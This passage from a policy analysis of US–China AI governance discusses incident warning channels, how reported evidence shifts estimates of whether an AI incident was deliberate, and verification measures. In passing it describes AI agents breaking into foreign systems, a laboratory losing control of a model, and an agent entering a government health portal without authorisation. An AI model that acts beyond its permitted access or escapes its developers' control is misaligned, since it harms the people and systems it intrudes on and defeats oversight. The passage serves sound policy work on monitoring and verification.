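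The two countries had made more progress on a narrower question in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither understanding came with inspections, and it is hard to see how inspections could work, because an officer who approves every computer recommendation without thinking looks the same from outside as one who considers each. Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in their "dead zone" because of this sort of problem.

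Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they would probably have to decide the future of the tariff truce there, which may leave little time for AI.

### What an incident channel can verify

A warning channel carries messages that one government chooses to send. It can help the other government respond to an accident, and it might stop both from mistaking an accident for an attack. It cannot show that a country has stayed below a compute threshold, because nobody would report a forbidden training run through it. Silence on the channel doesn't prove much either, since a government could hide an incident.

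Even a message may not prove much on its own. Suppose that AI agents running in China break into an American power company, and Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. Beijing reports that it was an accident. A government that had suffered an accident would certainly say so, but an attacker might say the same 80% of the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate falls only to

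(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

Now suppose that Beijing also shuts the agents down within an hour and hands over their activity logs. If a government would do this after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to about 11%. The value of the channel therefore depends mostly on what the parties agree to send with a warning. A rule requiring logs and a prompt shutdown would give them evidence that the channel alone does not provide.

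The Chernobyl disaster shows how outside evidence can force a closed state to disclose an accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. Other countries can partly check compliance because their own instruments can detect radiation that crosses their borders.

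AI incidents that reach foreign computers are similar. The victim may have its own records, as Hugging Face did, to compare with what the responsible country reports. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model but contained it in its own building, no foreign instrument would detect it. Washington would learn of the incident through a channel only if the laboratory told Beijing and Beijing chose to pass it on.

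Reporting can be slow in open countries too. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal 84 days before the company told the government. If the portal had been Chinese and the new channel had existed, Washington would have had nothing from OpenAI to pass on until then. The channel can only be as fast as the domestic rules that require companies to report to their own governments. On paper, China's one-hour deadline for reporting some serious cyber incidents gives it an advantage.

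A hotline also depends on governments answering it. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Washington and Moscow built that habit by sending test messages over their hotline every hour. American and Chinese officials could rehearse their response to a fictional incident every few months, which would show whether the people on duty knew whom to tell and what they were allowed to share.

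The dialogue could do more for verification than the warning line. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapidly growing AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. American and Chinese engineers could start with equipment that neither side considers secret, for example by testing whether a power sensor can be used to identify a training run on an ordinary commercial chip. They would learn something about each other's standards of evidence without either side having to let inspectors into a working laboratory.
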